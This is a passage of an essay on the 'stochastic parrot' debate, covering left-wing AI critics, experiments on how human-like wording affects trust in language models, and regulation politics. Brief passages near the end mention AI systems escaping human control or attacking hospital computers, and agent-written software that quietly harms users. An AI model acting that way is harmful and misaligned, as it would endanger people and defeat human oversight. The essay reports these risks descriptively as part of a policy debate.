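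Merchant disputed the charge in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points to polls showing that Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to local coalitions that have stopped data centres, and to the 2023 film and television strikes, in which actors and writers demanded limits on AI and had wide public support. He attributes much of this to left-wing criticism and some of it to the industry's chief executives, who frightened people. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Merchant said he would "definitely not go so far" as to call AI useless, and mentioned that it can write code.

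Merchant and Kagan-Kans are measuring different things, since a movement can win support for its policies while its magazines misjudge the technology. Kagan-Kans himself says that left-of-centre politicians were taking AI more seriously than left-wing intellectuals were. One of those politicians, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores, told Kagan-Kans that constituents came to him worried about what AI could do rather than dismissing it.

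Catherine Bracy works at TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 Californian groups seeking rules for AI. She agrees with Merchant that such groups have made progress, but in *The Critics are Right* she mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. She says anyone working in left-wing AI policy has to admit how widespread the dismissive view is. She thinks recent gains owe a lot to the industry's own bad behaviour, and that whether AI is truly revolutionary matters little politically because it is already changing people's lives.

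Bracy's main complaint is about how progressives talk about technology, and it has little to do with the word "parrot." She says that progressives talk about "algorithmic bias" and corporate power, while conservatives talk about children, relationships and the dignity of work. She wants a story about what it means to be human, and says nobody can tell one after conceding that the technology is unimportant. But Bender, who helped coin "stochastic parrot," objected that Altman's tweet about everyone being one belittles people in order to make machines look better. Somebody could build the kind of story Bracy wants on that objection without claiming that the machines don't work.

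Bracy also describes a conference in New Orleans that brought together religious leaders, right-wing influencers, progressives like her, and parents whose children had been harmed. They wrote a joint declaration on how people should govern AI. To do this, they evidently did not first need to agree on what a language model is.

### Criticism that doesn't need models to fail

Salvaggio criticized some sentences in the 2021 passage, but he has tried to keep the phrase without suggesting that the models are useless. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes systems of AI agents as "stochastic flocks", in which many parrots work on each other's output. He grants that these systems write code that works and that users are right to notice the improvement. He thinks this usefulness makes the old objections more urgent, because a product nobody used would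 not threaten jobs or the environment.

His examples mostly involve software that would look like a success to whoever made it but fails someone else. A man has an agent write a household budget program with one of his own circumstances fixed in the code. It works perfectly for him but leads a single mother who uses it into overdraft fees. A small town's program for scheduling rubbish collection sends every request to a spreadsheet that it deletes each night. When a government uses agents to decide benefits, errors can build up unnoticed until a pensioner loses money she was owed.

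Salvaggio says that expert criticism of language models never depended on their being useless. This is true of the 2021 paper. Its warnings about energy, skewed data and fake extremist posts would all stand if models were excellent, and the last depends on models writing convincingly. The claim is less clearly true of *The AI Con*, whose prediction that AI won't replace people's jobs relies on limits to what AI can do. In *On Flocks*, a follow-up in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio concedes that "lazy critique" exists and often assumes that the market or the public will suddenly realise that models do nothing, but he doesn't count it as serious scholarship. If relying on uselessness is enough to make a critic unserious, his claim is true by definition.

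Bender disliked Salvaggio's defence. She wrote that she had stopped reading at its first sentence, "AI technology is advancing," and later asked how he was measuring the advance. She also questioned his remark that critics can object to models without denying what they can do, which she thought implied that she and her co-authors were denying something. Salvaggio answered that models can produce text, images and code that sometimes give people what they asked for. If even that looks like a concession to the industry, the authors' narrow meaning seems unlikely to displace the popular one.

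Salvaggio had also said that he was moving away from the phrase when writing about agents. After defending it to a room of AI developers in San Francisco, he had concluded that people often stop listening once they hear it. Bender replied that the phrase had become a test of loyalty, and that this was "not unrelated to misogyny". Salvaggio agreed, noting that the metaphor for language models that attracts the most sustained abuse comes from a paper by a group of women. Bender urged him to consider what privilege allowed him to stop using the phrase when the abuse became tiresome.

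There is good reason to take seriously the possibility that sexism affects how people treat the phrase. An essay in Startwords, a Princeton journal of digital humanities, describes the harassment and defamation that Gebru and Mitchell suffered online after Google dismissed them. It would be harder to isolate the effect of sexism on the phrase's reception, because the phrase is far better known than its rivals, with some 8,000 citations, and would attract more attacks in any case. A fair comparison would give readers the same argument under a man's name and a woman's. Sexism among a claim's critics has no excuse even if the claim is wrong, but it doesn't show that the claim is right, so Gyges's argument about surveillance has to be judged on its merits.

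Bender's point matters more for the practical decision. A writer who drops the phrase because it annoys developers may reach more of them. But if their annoyance comes partly from contempt for the women who wrote it, the writer has also let that contempt limit the words critics may use. Salvaggio wants to tell someone who finds a coding agent useful about the labour and energy behind it. He can do that without the phrase and still defend its authors when people abuse them.

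### What would settle it

Most of these arguments depend on claims about how readers react, which researchers can test.

| Claim | What an experiment should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| Plain wording reduces misplaced trust | Readers accept fewer wrong answers but about as many right ones |
| Plain wording keeps attention on companies | Readers blame the developer more and the system less |
| The parrot image makes people underestimate models | Readers expect models to fail at tasks they can do |
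| The parrot image weakens demand for regulation | Readers who meet the phrase want fewer rules |
| The phrase loses critics their audience | Chatbot users reject the same article more often when it contains the phrase |

The experiments described below concern the first two claims, and they compare human-like with mechanical language in general, not the parrot phrase in particular.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), which Bender co-wrote, was one of the earliest studies to test whether people trust a product more when it is described in human-like language. The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two personal assistants or two services giving legal advice, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one in human-like language and one without it. The 954 participants saw one product of each pair in human-like language and the other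 in plain language, and chose which to trust. They chose the product with the human-like pitch 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%. When they chose which product would give its users better results, the figure was again 51%. Neither result differs significantly from the 50% expected if the wording made no difference.

In the first of Inie and colleagues' two rounds, human-like pitches did better for recommendation services and personal assistants but worse for drones. In the second round, they changed the kind of human-like language in each pitch, for example replacing words about knowing with words about acting. The slight preference for human-like pitches remained for the same products, so it seems to depend more on the product than on the kind of wording. Five of the 32 comparisons between pairs across the two rounds were statistically significant, compared with the one or two expected by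 chance.

Participants had to choose between products that didn't exist. Their comments suggest that many picked whichever would do less damage if it failed, such as a vehicle that carried goods instead of passengers, so the wording may have had little chance to affect their choices. Inie and colleagues also classify biological metaphors for computing, such as "neurons", as human-like language, and by that standard "parrot" should probably count too.

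Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) later tested the same idea by giving people several pages to read, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions each. For example, one version said that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". They analysed answers from 815 Americans, who gave their views on AI before and after reading.

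One question bears directly on the accountability argument. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find the place closed. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the system by how responsible each was. Other questions asked whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. The wording had no substantial effect on the answers to any of these questions, and the statistical analysis favoured an effect of zero or close to it. The experiment could detect a change, because 97 of the 815 participants instead read articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI, and their views shifted considerably.

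This is fairly strong evidence against a large immediate effect. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. By 2026 everyone in the study had presumably read and heard a lot of language describing AI in human terms, and half an hour of plain prose could hardly undo any effect of that.

Changing the message has more effect than changing the vocabulary. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed three groups a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, while a fourth group saw no video. All 470 participants then rated how far models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired, on a scale from one to seven. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, against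 2.40 in the other groups. The machine video made no clear difference compared with no video, so it did not correct beliefs that people already held.

People's trust in models did not rise with their belief that models have minds. People who watched the tool video trusted models' output more (4.77 out of 7) than people who watched the companion video (4.31). Describing something as a mere tool may suggest that it is reliable, as tools usually are. The result counts against the view that people trust models too much because of human-like language.

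The second experiment by Chen and colleagues gives the best support for mechanical descriptions. In August 2025, 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. One said that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to accept such answers. The video seems to have made them more alert to visible errors. Chatbot users most need protection from false answers that are consistent and confident, which contain no such clue. The video also explained how a model generates text. The phrase "stochastic parrot" explains this to very few people, and Bender remarked in the 2025 interview that most people don't know what "stochastic" means.

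Showing people the randomness in a model's answers doesn't obviously help. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, a single answer from GPT-4 and, separately, two sets of ten answers to the same question. They found no significant change in trust or in how human the system seemed, though with so few people they could have detected only a very large change. Several participants took agreement among the ten answers as a sign of reliability, and one thought that varied answers about who invented the lightbulb showed how much the system knew. But most of the answers can agree and still be wrong. One puzzle asked which of three girls has an elder brother, and eight of the ten answers that the paper reproduces name Keira, who is the eldest child in her family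 and so has no elder brother.

People seem to rely more on a language model's advice when they think it is competent. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Participants then saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's, which actually came from earlier participants, and could change their answer. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. Those who thought it more conscious did not take it more often, and those who credited it with more feelings took it slightly less. These are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if a person's beliefs changed.

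If the pattern does reflect cause and effect, it is awkward for the phrase's defenders. The phrase originally meant that a model has no inner life and intends nothing, but persuading people that a model isn't conscious would do little to reduce over-reliance. The popular meaning, that a model is incompetent, would reduce reliance more, but it is false and would put people off good answers as well as bad ones. Denying that a model has intentions might also lower people's estimate of its competence, because Colombatto and colleagues counted planning and deciding as part of intelligence.

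How a chatbot talks may matter more than how journalists describe it. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found, across more than 2,000 conversations, that people trusted models more when the models seemed warm and appeared to grasp what the user was thinking. Bender and Inie raise a related objection to products that say "I" and hold conversations. A rule about how chatbots present themselves would reach everyone who uses one, including people who never read an article about AI.

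### Demand for regulation

Nobody has tested as directly whether the parrot image weakens demand for regulation, but one of the phrase's authors has called for a good deal of it. In *Oversight of AI*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) proposed policies on measuring training data, testing models, transparency, and making developers consider likely harms in advance. So a person can hold the parrot view and want strict rules. However, Kempt and Lavie were worried about people who know only the phrase, and Mitchell also knows the argument behind it.

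Statements by left-of-centre politicians before the American elections of November 2026 offer a rough check on the charge of political neglect. Transformer reports that Bores was running for Congress on a platform that emphasised AI regulation, and that a strategist for the New York politician Zohran Mamdani wanted every candidate to embrace "an aggressive vision" on the subject. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that Congress was discussing AI far too little. Bracy also cites essays on AI and human dignity by Chris Murphy and Pete Buttigieg, two Democrats who she thinks will probably run for president in 2028.

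Left-wing politicians, at least, don't seem to have ignored AI. This fits Merchant's account better than the headline of Kagan-Kans's article, although Kagan-Kans himself gave several of these examples as exceptions. But the examples are almost no evidence about the effect of calling models parrots. Americans may have become wary of the industry partly because critics had mocked it for five years, or in spite of critics who told them there was nothing to worry about. A data centre next door would annoy people whatever they thought a language model was. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar groups of voters, only some of which had heard models called parrots, and elections don't provide such groups.

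### Present harms and existential risk

Critics of the industry also disagree about which dangers deserve attention. One group worries mainly about harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, and another about future systems that could escape human control and kill everyone. TIME's profile *Margaret Mitchell* places her in neither the utopian nor the dystopian camp. She thinks that AI is less powerful than many people claim, and that talk of it ending the world helps the companies selling it by making their products seem impressive.

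The companies' behaviour makes this suspicion understandable. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a Cambridge research programme on the future of AI, told Transformer that when chief executives warn that their technology might destroy the world while they keep building it, they look to newcomers like either psychopaths or people who don't believe what they are saying. He also said people regularly call him a useful idiot for the industry. Bracy complains, from the other side, that AI safety groups seem to save their harshest criticism for progressives like her. *My cover story in Jacobin*, a post about an article for the American socialist magazine, calls the quarrel vitriolic and argues that the left is leaving unelected technology capitalists to write what amounts to a constitution for a new power.

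Experiments could also test whether warnings of catastrophe help the companies. In the study by Hou and colleagues, people who read such warnings afterwards described chatbots in more human terms, which gives some support to the idea that talk of doom makes the technology seem more like a mind. But an investor and a voter may react to the same warning in opposite ways, so researchers would have to find out whether it makes readers more eager to buy the product or to restrict it. Merchant thinks the chief executives' own warnings have added to Americans' worries about AI, which would make those warnings poor advertising.

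Calling models parrots in the original sense, that they produce language without communicative intent, has little bearing on the dispute between people who worry about AI taking control and critics of its present harms. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it intends to communicate anything. Only the popular sense, that models are useless, supports one side, because a useless machine could not take control of anything. But that sense also stops people from noticing the surveillance and job losses that worry critics of present harms, so neither group has much reason to defend it.

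The two groups could support many of the same rules. Requiring developers to test a model before release, report serious incidents and pay for damage would help the pensioner who loses her benefits, and would also give warning of a system slipping out of control. They would still disagree over some rules, such as one that let only a few licensed companies train the most powerful models. That rule might reassure someone who fears extinction, but someone who thinks those companies already have too much power would expect it to give them more.
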